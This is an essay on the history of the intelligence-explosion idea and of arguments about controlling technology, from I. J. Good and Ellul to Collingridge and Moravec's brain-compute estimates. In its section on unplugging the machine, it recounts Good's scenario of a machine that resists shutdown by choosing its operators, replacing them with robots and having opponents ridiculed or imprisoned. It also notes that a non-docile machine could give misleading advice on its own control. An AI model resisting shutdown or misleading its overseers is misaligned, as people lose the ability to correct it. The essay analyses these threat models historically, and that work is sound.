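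The case that a better designer will design a still better one is stronger than Good's brief wording suggests. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design. If it designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

The reasoning can fail if luck played a large part in creating the first machine. People might try many designs and happen on a machine much better than they could have produced deliberately. That machine could be a better designer than they are and still be unable to design its own equal without luck, though it could presumably try more designs.

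Good also considered an obstacle from a science-fiction story he had read, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. His answer works if the machine cares only about keeping its position. But if it has aims of its own and cannot be sure that an improved version would share them, it has the same reason to hesitate over an upgrade as over a replacement.

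**The gains do not shrink.** Even if every machine designs a better one, intelligence need not rise very far. Walsh's example, with gains that halve each round, is one case, and the same is true of any series whose gains shrink by a fixed proportion. Let intelligence start at 1, let the first round add $g$, and let every later gain be $c$ times the one before it. After $n$ rounds, intelligence is

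$$I_n = 1 + g + gc + gc^2 + \dots + gc^{n-1}$$

If $c$ is below 1, the total can never exceed $1 + g/(1-c)$, but if $c$ is 1 or more, it has no limit. In the table, the first round always adds 10%, so $g = 0.1$.

| Rounds | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.9$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.88 | 3.00 | 6.73 |
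| 50 | 1.20 | 1.99 | 6.00 | 117 |
| Limit | 1.20 | 2.00 | none | none |

All four machines can improve themselves, and they are at the same level after one round. In the first column, improvement has effectively stopped by the tenth round. In the last, each machine is 10% better than the one before, so intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold after fifty rounds. Good's premises about design do not determine which column is right.

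Good comes closest to arguing for steady gains when he discusses cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He made a similar point with the baby Newton in his 1962 essay, where he noted that Newton's brain was not much larger or more expensive than anyone else's, yet could do far more.

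This is some evidence that progress would not stall around the human level. It is much weaker evidence about progress above that level, where there are no brains to compare. It also concerns the resources needed for construction, while the difficulty may be in knowing what to construct. Nobody knows how to produce another Newton deliberately, even though the first took few resources.

Good considered one reason why the gains might shrink. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would have insurmountable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can become too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations. Neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a larger head would make people top-heavy. Being top-heavy is not a problem for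 a machine the size of a building, so if Good was right about the brain, we can infer little about machines from its limits.

The objection from shrinking gains therefore shows that self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion, but it is less useful as a forecast, for two reasons. First, the improvements can approach a limit that is far beyond human intelligence. With $c = 0.99$ in the example above, the limit is 11 times the starting level. Second, whether the gains shrink depends on how they are measured. Suppose that successive machines get each step of a task right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. Measured by the share of correct steps, the gains shrink tenfold in each round, and the score can never exceed 100%. But the average number of steps per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so the gains grow if one measures the length of task a machine can finish.

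Yudkowsky later treated Good's argument as a question about growth rates: how much extra intelligence a system gets by reinvesting what it already has. That is a better question than whether a machine can improve itself, but it has to include time, since Good meant "explosive" as a statement about speed. Take the last column of the table and let the first round last one year. If every round takes a year, the fifty rounds take 50 years. If each machine works faster in proportion to its intelligence, so that rounds get shorter, they take just under 11 years, and the formula reaches infinity soon afterwards. If each round takes 10% longer than the one before, because better machines are harder to design, they take nearly 1,200 years. (Solomonoff's equation of 1985 includes time explicitly.)

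### The docile machine

In the most famous sentence of his 1965 paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Many quotations end there, including those in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, and on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The rest of the sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

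Leaving out the condition changes the meaning considerably, because Good wrote that machines would do all further inventing for us only if people kept control of them. He did not expect people to know how to do this, so they would have to ask the machine. Barrat also complains about the omission and reads the condition this way.

People would have trouble trusting a machine's advice about how to control it, because a machine that isn't docile can give advice that sounds as helpful as a docile machine's honest advice. They would need an independent way to tell the two kinds of machine apart, and a machine that far surpasses them in every intellectual activity is the hardest to check. Good may have meant only that the first machine would be manageable because people had educated it, and that it could help control the more powerful machines it designed. On that reading the proposal is not circular,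 but it depends heavily on the first machine's education having worked. He kept to the same approach in 1982, suggesting in a passage in lukeprog's timeline that one might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making machines ethical.

Good himself left out the condition when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his conclusions, 45 pages later, so people who leave it out have some excuse.

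### Unplugging the machine

Five years later, Good was more worried about control. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, is mostly a general survey. It sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentions a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, apparently in 1993 or 1994.

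Good proposed that people start an association to consider the dangers, and hoped they would thoroughly discuss "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. Even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, he wrote, the consequences would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. The proposal attracted little notice.

Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. lukeprog reproduces Good's reply, which describes how a machine might make the switch useless:

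1. The machine recommends who its operators should be. It suggests good pay and chooses older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who smashed textile machinery in the nineteenth century.
4. If necessary, it later has them imprisoned or executed.

Until the last step, the machine needs no weapons and breaks no rules. It gives advice that people find convenient, and by the time anyone wants to use the switch, nobody near it would use it. The story's weak point is its starting assumption that people have already given the machine enough influence for its staffing recommendations to count. But this is not a strange assumption, since they would have built the machine for its advice.

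The story also requires the machine to have a reason to stay on. Any task gives it one, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot finish the task once switched off. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they do that of politicians.

Good also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people altogether. If machines cannot be conscious, their society might be complex and interesting, but no one would be there to appreciate it. Good gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He then argued that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had a value below zero, so the zombie world would be preferable to them. This follows if one accepts both values, but because the comparison is with some of the worst societies of the past, it doesn't show that a zombie world would be better than whatever future people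 would otherwise have had.

### Good's change of mind

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Years later his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he said he had written during the Cold War, and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

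The evidence that Good changed his mind is fairly good but thin. He wrote the passage himself, in a document for an official purpose, and Pendleton independently remembered the change. But the passage is only a few sentences long, contains no argument apart from the remark about competition, and reached the public only through Barrat, whose book warns against superintelligent machines and who therefore had reason to welcome it. Barrat is also unreliable on some details. He dates Good's work on neural networks for IBM to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to 1962, although Good had already described the explosion in his 1959 IBM report. These errors and Barrat's own views give little reason to doubt a direct quotation. Virginia Tech, where Good had taught since 1967, reissued the 1965 paper in 2005 with "survival" still in its first sentence, but this is weak evidence that Good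 still held his earlier view, because a university reprinting an old paper would hardly change its opening.

Good's reversal is also smaller than Barrat suggests. Barrat had grouped him with optimists such as Kurzweil, but Good had mentioned the possible extermination of the human race in 1959, and in 1965 he had left open whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. By 1998 Good had changed his mind about which outcome was likely and what competition between nations would do. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle the matter between themselves.

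## Why technological change seemed impossible to stop: Ellul, Toffler, Winner and Collingridge

Good made only one remark about international competition, but other writers had by then spent decades on the wider problem of why societies find technology so hard to control. Four of them proposed different mechanisms, none of which requires a machine cleverer than a person. If they were right, people were losing control of technology long before any singularity. The strongest version of this view, that technology develops by its own logic and escapes human direction, is called autonomous technology.

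### Ellul and the most efficient method

Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and lay theologian in Bordeaux, published *La Technique* in 1954. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964. Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people have worked out rationally to get the most result for the least effort, so the term covers advertising campaigns and athletes' training schedules as well as assembly lines.

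Ellul argued that once people can measure how well each method works, the most efficient one looks like the only reasonable choice, and anyone who prefers another has to justify it. The person choosing is then only "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the job just as well. Winner (1977) quotes the passage at length in *Autonomous Technology*. Techniques also depend on one another, so adopting one creates pressure to adopt the next. In Ellul's example, separate local electricity networks cost more and cause engineering problems, so engineers connect them. The same happens in other industries, and in his view only the state can coordinate the large systems that result.

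Ellul also proposed two laws of technical progress. It is irreversible within a given civilization, and it tends to advance by geometric progression, because each new technique makes several others possible. Geometric progression is exponential growth, so Ellul held a version of the curve claim in 1954, although he had no figures for it. But in *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) told readers not to imagine that technologies would develop indefinitely, and he dismissed the computer-run city of Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* as a myth that would never come true.

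The argument is weak because efficiency is a ratio, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. A car is usually faster than a bus door to door, but it uses more fuel and street space per passenger. Ellul half concedes this in the passage about choice, where people abandon a method that is excellent from one point of view because it is less efficient from another. Measurement can't settle which point of view should prevail. Ellul answered that modern people have stopped asking. He thought they still talk about happiness and justice, but that the words have lost their content and no longer guide decisions. This is a claim about habits, and it is probably true of some institutions and false of others. It is most plausible where rivals force a single measure on one another, as firms do with costs and armies do with weapons.

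At a conference where Ellul's ideas were discussed, an early reader, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, agreed with much of Ellul's essay but complained that he "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In his foreword to the American edition, he named three things that could prove his forecast wrong: a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who see the danger and decide to change course. So when he wrote that people have no choice, he was describing how they behave, and he allowed that they might behave differently.

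### Toffler and the pace of change

The American journalist Alvin Toffler worried that people might choose every new technology freely and still be unable to cope with so many at once. In *Future Shock* (1970), he used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where yes may mean no, though a traveller, unlike someone suffering from future shock, can go home.

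Toffler argued that technology "feeds on itself" because new machines and ideas help people produce more of both. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) identifies this as a positive feedback loop. People, however, adapt at a limited pace. If change keeps accelerating, the gap between change and adaptation must eventually become too wide, whichever technologies are involved. For this reason, Toffler thought the speed of change sometimes matters more than its direction.

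Toffler's evidence for acceleration was mixed. He used the same curve of travel speeds, from camel caravans to space capsules, that had impressed Stine, but the curve had just flattened. His figures on household goods were better. American appliances introduced before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959 took eight.

The evidence that acceleration makes people ill is weaker. Toffler relied on work by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to life events and found that people with high totals were more likely to fall sick. But the highest scores on their scale go to the death of a spouse, divorce and marital separation, and none of the 43 events is the arrival of a new technology. The effect is also small. In a 1970 study of some 2,500 American sailors, the correlation between life changes and later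 illness was about 0.12, so life changes accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in illness.

Toffler warned of a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people quickly learned to control the rate of change. More than fifty years later, they have not learned to control it, yet it is hard to point to such a breakdown. One possible reason is that change did not accelerate as he expected. A later critique on Resilience, a website on energy and the environment, points out that population growth, economic growth and productivity growth have all slowed. Another possible reason is that he blamed technology for upheavals that had other causes. Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that the disruptions of the 1960s came from people, not machines.

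The argument is probably stronger for institutions. A person can ignore most new products, but a legislature that takes five years to write a rule has a problem if the industry it regulates changes every two. Even so, the problem would be one of speed, and Toffler thought societies could do something about it. His chapter on "taming technology" proposes an ombudsman to investigate complaints about new technologies and a process for screening them before they come into use.

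### Winner and the system that chooses its own purpose

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, tried to explain how technology could escape control while people are visibly in charge of it. He did not believe that the car drives itself. He argued that large technical organisations gradually change what the driver wants, a process he called reverse adaptation: "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". It works as follows:

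1. A large system, such as a power company or an aerospace firm, depends on suppliers, customers and governments that it does not control.
2. Its investments are so large and slow that a surprise from any of them could ruin it. Its managers therefore plan, and try to bring whatever they depend on under their control.
3. The purpose of the system is also something they depend on. If the public stops wanting what the system supplies, the investment is lost.
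4. The managers therefore work on the purpose as well, and persuade the public to want what the system is able to produce.

None of these steps requires a conspiracy or even bad motives. Winner held that it matters little who is in charge, because any intelligent person in the same position with the same information would make much the same decisions.

He gave several examples. Power companies advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, asteroid colonies and missions to Mars, each time arguing that the country should not break up such a good team. Reverse adaptation can also happen without lobbying. When American college entrance exams were multiple-choice, schools taught pupils to pass them, and teachers came to worry that pupils were losing the ability to write.

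Winner suggested testing the theory by calculating how much of the federal budget went to purposes that technical systems had created for themselves, but he did not attempt it. NASA provides a partial test. It found a new purpose in the shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Winner also listed the American supersonic airliner among his examples, although Congress had cancelled it six years before his book came out. Reverse adaptation seems to be a real and common pressure, but organised opponents can defeat it. Winner more or less accepted this, writing that the pattern was not universal and that he did not think it inherently wrong.

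His other argument is that most people do not understand the devices on which their lives depend well enough to build or repair them, and that specialists know only their own part. Computers make this worse by hiding processes that clerks used to carry out in plain view. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had already tried one remedy, a general theory of systems that would unify the sciences, but he ended up complaining that it had become one more specialty.

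People can take a bath without understanding plumbing, so it is fair to ask why a lack of understanding matters. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments do not need an overall view either, because they can make small changes and adjust to the results. Winner objected that people who only use a system's products have no say in how it works or what it is for. His objection is an incomplete reply to Lindblom, because small adjustments do correct many mistakes. They are least useful when a mistake shows up only after everyone has come to depend on the system.

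### Collingridge and leaded petrol

That delay is the subject of the best-known argument in this literature. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody then knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, thought that better forecasting would not solve this problem, which is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

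One of his cases was lead in petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a trace of lead cured "knocking", in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and damages the engine. Nothing much depended on lead at that point. Over the following decades, several other things changed to fit it:

- Engines that did not knock could compress the fuel more strongly and get more power from it, so manufacturers built high-compression engines.
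- Oil companies built refineries to produce cheaper petrol that was good enough for these engines only after they had added lead.
- Drivers bought the cars and kept them for ten years or more.

By the 1970s nobody could easily change petrol, engines or refineries without changing the others. Refiners could make unleaded petrol of the same quality, but this took new equipment and more crude oil. Engines that ran on lower-quality petrol used more of it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and he listed competition, long lead times and large scale as further reasons mature technologies become inflexible.

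The example fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first, because people knew about the poison and a substitute while change was still easy. Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World* that a Greek physician described the harmful effects of lead in the first century AD. Several refinery workers died in 1924 while handling the new additive, and its makers suspended sales for about a year. At government hearings in 1925, General Motors researchers claimed that there was no alternative. But Kovarik finds in *ETHYL* that only a few years earlier researchers had expected ethyl alcohol, which also prevents knocking, to be the fuel of the future.

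They did not know what small doses of lead from exhaust fumes would do to millions of children, and good evidence took another fifty years. But ignorance is only part of the explanation. The companies had an interest in lead from the beginning and most of the expertise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues, in general terms, that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than the order of events Collingridge stressed.

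Events after 1980 also qualify the argument. American law already required new cars to have cleaner exhausts, and their catalytic converters stopped working if the fuel contained lead. As old cars wore out, demand for leaded petrol fell and removing the rest became cheaper. Britain banned it for ordinary use from 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Entrenchment delayed the change by decades but did not prevent it. The damage lasts longer than the technology. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports that eight centuries of Greek and Roman lead working left at most 15% as much lead on Greenland's ice sheet as petrol has since the 1930s, and that lead will not be removed.

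Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. Applied to petrol in 1925, this would have meant keeping alcohol fuel in production alongside lead, so that refiners could switch to it. The advice is good, but a company that pays to keep a spare option may lose to one that doesn't. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with his work in depth.

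### Four meanings of "irreversible"

These writers, and many since, call technological change irreversible without always meaning the same thing.

| Meaning | Who argues it | Can people still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot forget how to do it | Ellul | Yes, they can know how and refrain |
| It costs too much to undo | Collingridge | Yes, at a price that may fall as equipment wears out |
| No single actor can stop it | Collingridge, on competition | Only together, or if the rivals turn out not to matter |
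| Nobody understands the whole | Winner | Yes, but without knowing what else will fail |

The table omits Toffler because his argument is about people's limited ability to adapt to change. A society could suffer from future shock even if every change were reversible.

Ellul claimed that progress cannot go backwards, but he did little to demonstrate it. People do forget techniques. The Tasmanians in Kremer's comparison had no bone tools when Europeans arrived, but archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania that are several thousand years old. Rich countries can also lose techniques quickly. When American engineers needed more of a classified material for nuclear warheads in the 2000s, they found that few records of the process survived from the 1980s and almost everyone who knew it had left, so they needed years to work it out again. People are much less likely to forget a technique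 when it is in print and thousands of people use it, as is usual for anything profitable.

Singularity writers went furthest with the claim that no single actor can stop. As Fisher and Severini note, Vinge added it to his case in 1993, and Drexler had argued in 1986 that a country that banned a dangerous technology would leave it to others. The claim is about incentives, so it holds only if the technology gives a decisive advantage and rivals cannot reach an agreement. Both conditions need evidence in each case.

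An operator can switch off a system that nobody fully understands, but doing so is risky because hospitals or water pumps may depend on it in ways that nobody has written down. Winner proposed what he called Luddism as a method of knowledge, in which people deliberately disconnect some systems for a while to learn what depends on them and whether they want the systems back.

### Weizenbaum's objection and the history of the bicycle

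Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commented on drafts of *Autonomous Technology*. He agreed that nobody understood the largest computer systems any longer. But in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that people were responsible for what they used computers for, and that the belief in inevitability, which he called "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", helped them avoid that responsibility.

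Weizenbaum had seen this firsthand. In 1966 he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was alarmed that some psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy. He objected whether or not machines could do the job. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can carry out, from choosing, which draws on human experience and values. He thought a computer should not be a judge even if it could produce the same rulings.

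Weizenbaum also questioned whether computers had been necessary. People often said that they had arrived just in time, because banks, armies and welfare offices could not otherwise have handled their growing volume of work. Weizenbaum replied that these institutions might have changed instead, for example by handing the work to smaller local offices, and that computers had allowed them to keep growing as they were. This is a good answer to Ellul, since the computer was the most efficient method only for people who had already decided to keep a central office.

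Weizenbaum's practical advice anticipated Collingridge. He wrote that researchers should avoid projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects unless these met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he thought would mainly help governments listen to telephone calls. A researcher could refuse to work on speech recognition, but others did the work, and it is now standard in mobile phones. Weizenbaum showed that individuals have a choice, but not that their choices together are enough to control technology.

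Still, if enough people believe that nobody can stop a technology, nobody will try, and the belief will seem correct. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay in Technology and Society, opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences, whether or not the belief is true.

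The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea of autonomous technology in a different way, by asking why designs turn out as they do. Their main case, in a 1984 article in *Social Studies of Science*, was the bicycle. The standard machine in the 1870s was the high-wheeler, which had a huge front wheel with the rider perched above it. Young athletic men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, though today it looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle. Women and older men found it dangerous, and it was also hard to ride in a long skirt. These groups disagreed about what made a good bicycle, and for almost twenty years makers tried out different designs for each of them.

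John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the fat tyres until riders who used them began to win. Low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres were now both comfortable and fast, which settled much of the dispute and allowed the groups to agree on one design. Pinch and Bijker called this "closure". Their approach, the social construction of technology, explains a design's success by the groups who wanted it, not by the design itself.

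*From Essentialism to Constructivism* classes Ellul among the theorists for whom technology shapes a whole way of life, whatever people intend to do with it. The history of the bicycle is a serious problem for that view, because "the most efficient bicycle" had no meaning until people had agreed on what bicycles were for. It is less of a problem for the others. Closure makes a design hard to change afterwards, as Collingridge would expect. Social groups decided which bicycle people got, but nobody in this history had to decide whether there should be bicycles at all. Winner later complained that such studies leave out groups with no voice in the design and pay little attention to how a technology affects people once it is in use.

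### An airliner and a moratorium

Scholars have studied how technologies arise much more than how they end, which *Technologies in Decline* calls an innovation bias. This bias may have made technology look harder to stop than it is, because a list of successful technologies leaves out the ones people stopped. Two American cases from the 1970s show what it took to stop a technology.

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would help to build a supersonic airliner, and the government later agreed to pay most of the development costs of Boeing's design. In 1964 the Air Force made more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months of tests, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never get used to them. Opponents organised against the noise and the expense, and scientists said the planes might damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives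 voted 215 to 204 against further funding, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. By then the government had spent roughly a billion dollars.

Congress could stop the project because it was paying for it and private investors would not take over. The usual arguments about competition applied, since Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had its own aircraft, but they did not persuade enough members. Falling behind turned out to do very little harm, because Concorde was a poor business, with only 14 aircraft in airline service.

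The cancellation was nearly reversed in May 1971, when the House voted to revive the programme. But Boeing's chairman said that starting again would cost at least half a billion dollars more, and the Senate refused. Entrenchment now favoured cancellation, because after two months the teams were breaking up and restarting had become expensive. No American supersonic airliner has carried passengers in the 55 years since. The decision doesn't prevent new attempts, though. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land, and private companies are trying again.

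The pause in genetic engineering was voluntary and much shorter. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would spread resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

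About 140 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the experiments after a pause of about seven months. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms, and added a biological safeguard, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these guidelines into binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

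Several things made the pause easier to achieve than in other cases. The field was small, and the people who asked for the pause were among its leaders, so they were giving up their own experiments. A few public agencies paid for most of the work, and nobody was selling anything yet (Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976). Scientists lost little by waiting a few months, and everyone expected to start again. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach once many scientists worked for companies.

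Neither case is an example of a society giving up a technology that was profitable and already widespread. Congress dropped an aircraft that would probably have lost money, and the biologists postponed research that they later carried out. Societies did give up leaded petrol, but this took almost a century and required a substitute that motorists barely noticed. The record contradicts the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that stopping is rare when many rivals expect to gain from continuing.

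### Whether the singularity writers read these books

The early singularity writers show little sign of having drawn on this literature. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, before Ellul's book was available in English and before the other three books existed. Vinge's 1993 essay cites none of the four in its reference list, and Fisher and Severini find the precursor of his argument in Henry Adams. The resemblance between ideas such as Ellul's geometric progression and later curves of computing power is therefore probably a coincidence, or arises because these writers were all observing the same century.

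In 1999 Yudkowsky borrowed Toffler's phrase "future shock" to rank ideas about the future by "future shock level", with the singularity at the top. An influential mailing list took its name from the highest level. But Yudkowsky used the phrase to measure how startling an idea is, and did not adopt Toffler's theory that people can adapt only so fast.

Ellul's influence reached this debate through Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski had read *The Technological Society* in the early 1970s and admired it. His manifesto argues that people will come to depend so heavily on machines that they can no longer switch them off. Kurzweil quoted the manifesto at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to answer it. The computer scientist Bill Joy read the passage there and found it disturbingly persuasive despite its author. In a widely read article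 in *Wired* in 2000, he called on scientists to give up some lines of research.

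## Hans Moravec's forecast from computing power

Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but he did not explain the date. In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a graduate student in robotics at Stanford University, worked out a way to calculate the date. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, plotted how quickly computers were getting cheaper, and looked for the year when people could afford a machine that matched the brain. He repeated the calculation for more than twenty years, and his predicted date moved from the mid-1980s to the 2020s.

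### Slow computers as the explanation for AI's failures

AI had a poor reputation at the time. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had achieved little of what researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step, so a method that works on a toy problem fails on a real one. British funding fell sharply, and American military funding was becoming harder to get.

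Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, agreed that the results were "embarrassingly sparse", but he blamed a lack of computing power. He compared AI to aviation, where designers struggled while engines were too weak for their weight, but where even a shingle will fly with enough power. This diagnosis was welcome because it implied that AI researchers were not incompetent and that the electronics industry would solve their main problem whether or not anybody funded AI.

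It also explained why computers were good at algebra and bad at seeing. People find algebra harder, but Moravec thought that seeing takes far more computation, and that people don't notice this because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make seeing automatic. Others later named this observation Moravec's paradox. Early researchers could hardly have suspected that seeing takes more computation than algebra. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* points out that a computer that solved differential equations with ease must have seemed more than powerful enough to play with children's blocks.

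More computing power is a weak answer to Lighthill, though. If a program faces ten options at every step, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps further ahead. Moravec replied that designers can avoid this combinatorial explosion by building in stages, as evolution did with cells, organs and animals. He added that intelligence was probably not very hard to construct, since it had evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. This is a reasonable argument that a route exists, but engineers still have to find the stages, and evolution took about a billion years to get from the first neurons to people.

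### The first estimate

Moravec began with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, so he assumed that the brain performs a thousand such operations on each image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one of these operations, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

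He then made an estimate for the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10's maximum was ten million bits a second. The ratio is four million, which he described as about a million.

The two results agree less well than they seem to, because one covers only vision while the other covers everything. Moravec also calculated that a processor's own components, rewired for a single task, could handle about a trillion bits a second, which means much of the gap came from using a general-purpose machine.

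By Moravec's figures, electronics had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1950. He expected mass-produced microprocessors to cut the price a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A thousand dollars already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million such machines would cost a billion dollars in 1976 and a million dollars in 1986. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a popular version that *Analog* magazine published in 1979, Moravec (1976) supposed that machines as intelligent as people would appear in about ten years and would cost no more than a pocket calculator 15 years after that.

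The forecast failed badly, partly because the thousand dollars was the price of parts bought in bulk. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that a workstation as powerful as a PDP-10 still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. So a million dollars bought at most about a hundred PDP-10s' worth of computing in 1986, rather than the million he had expected. He also recalled that his first draft, from 1974, had assumed a programme on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars, a condition that does not appear in the 1976 essay.

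### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, did the calculation more carefully in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, because biologists understood it better than the rest of the nervous system and because computer vision programs did a similar job. The estimate has four steps:

1. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each of which reports on an edge or a movement at one point of the image.
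2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report.
3. The retina updates its reports about ten times a second, so matching it takes $10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$ operations a second.
4. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec used a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives $10^{13}$ operations a second, or ten trillion.

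The last step is the weakest, since nobody knew whether the rest of the brain works like the retina. Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone, arguing that neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. His new estimate was $10^{14}$.

Others have reached similar figures. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, used different assumptions about the retina in *Brain limits* and got between $10^{12}$ and $10^{14}$. Coefficient Giving's *brain computation report*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2020 after consulting more than 30 experts, includes Moravec's approach as one of four methods. Carlsmith thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough, which makes the 1988 figure low by only a factor of a hundred.

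Moravec (1988) estimated the cost in *Mind Children* by extending the historical fall in the price of computing. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. The personal computer is 10,000 times cheaper, which requires 13.3 halvings of the price. If each halving takes two years, the full drop takes 27 years, so the two dates are consistent if the supercomputer arrives in about 2003.

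### How little the date moves

Suppose that the brain needs $E$ times as much computing as Moravec thought, and that the price of computing halves every $T$ years. The date then moves back by

$$\text{delay} = T\log_2 E$$

The table uses $T = 2$.

| Operations a second needed | Error in Moravec's figure | Delay in years | Date of the $1,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | none | 0 | 2030 |
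| $10^{14}$ | 10 times | 7 | 2037 |
| $10^{16}$ | 1,000 times | 20 | 2050 |
| $10^{21}$ | 100 million times | 53 | 2083 |

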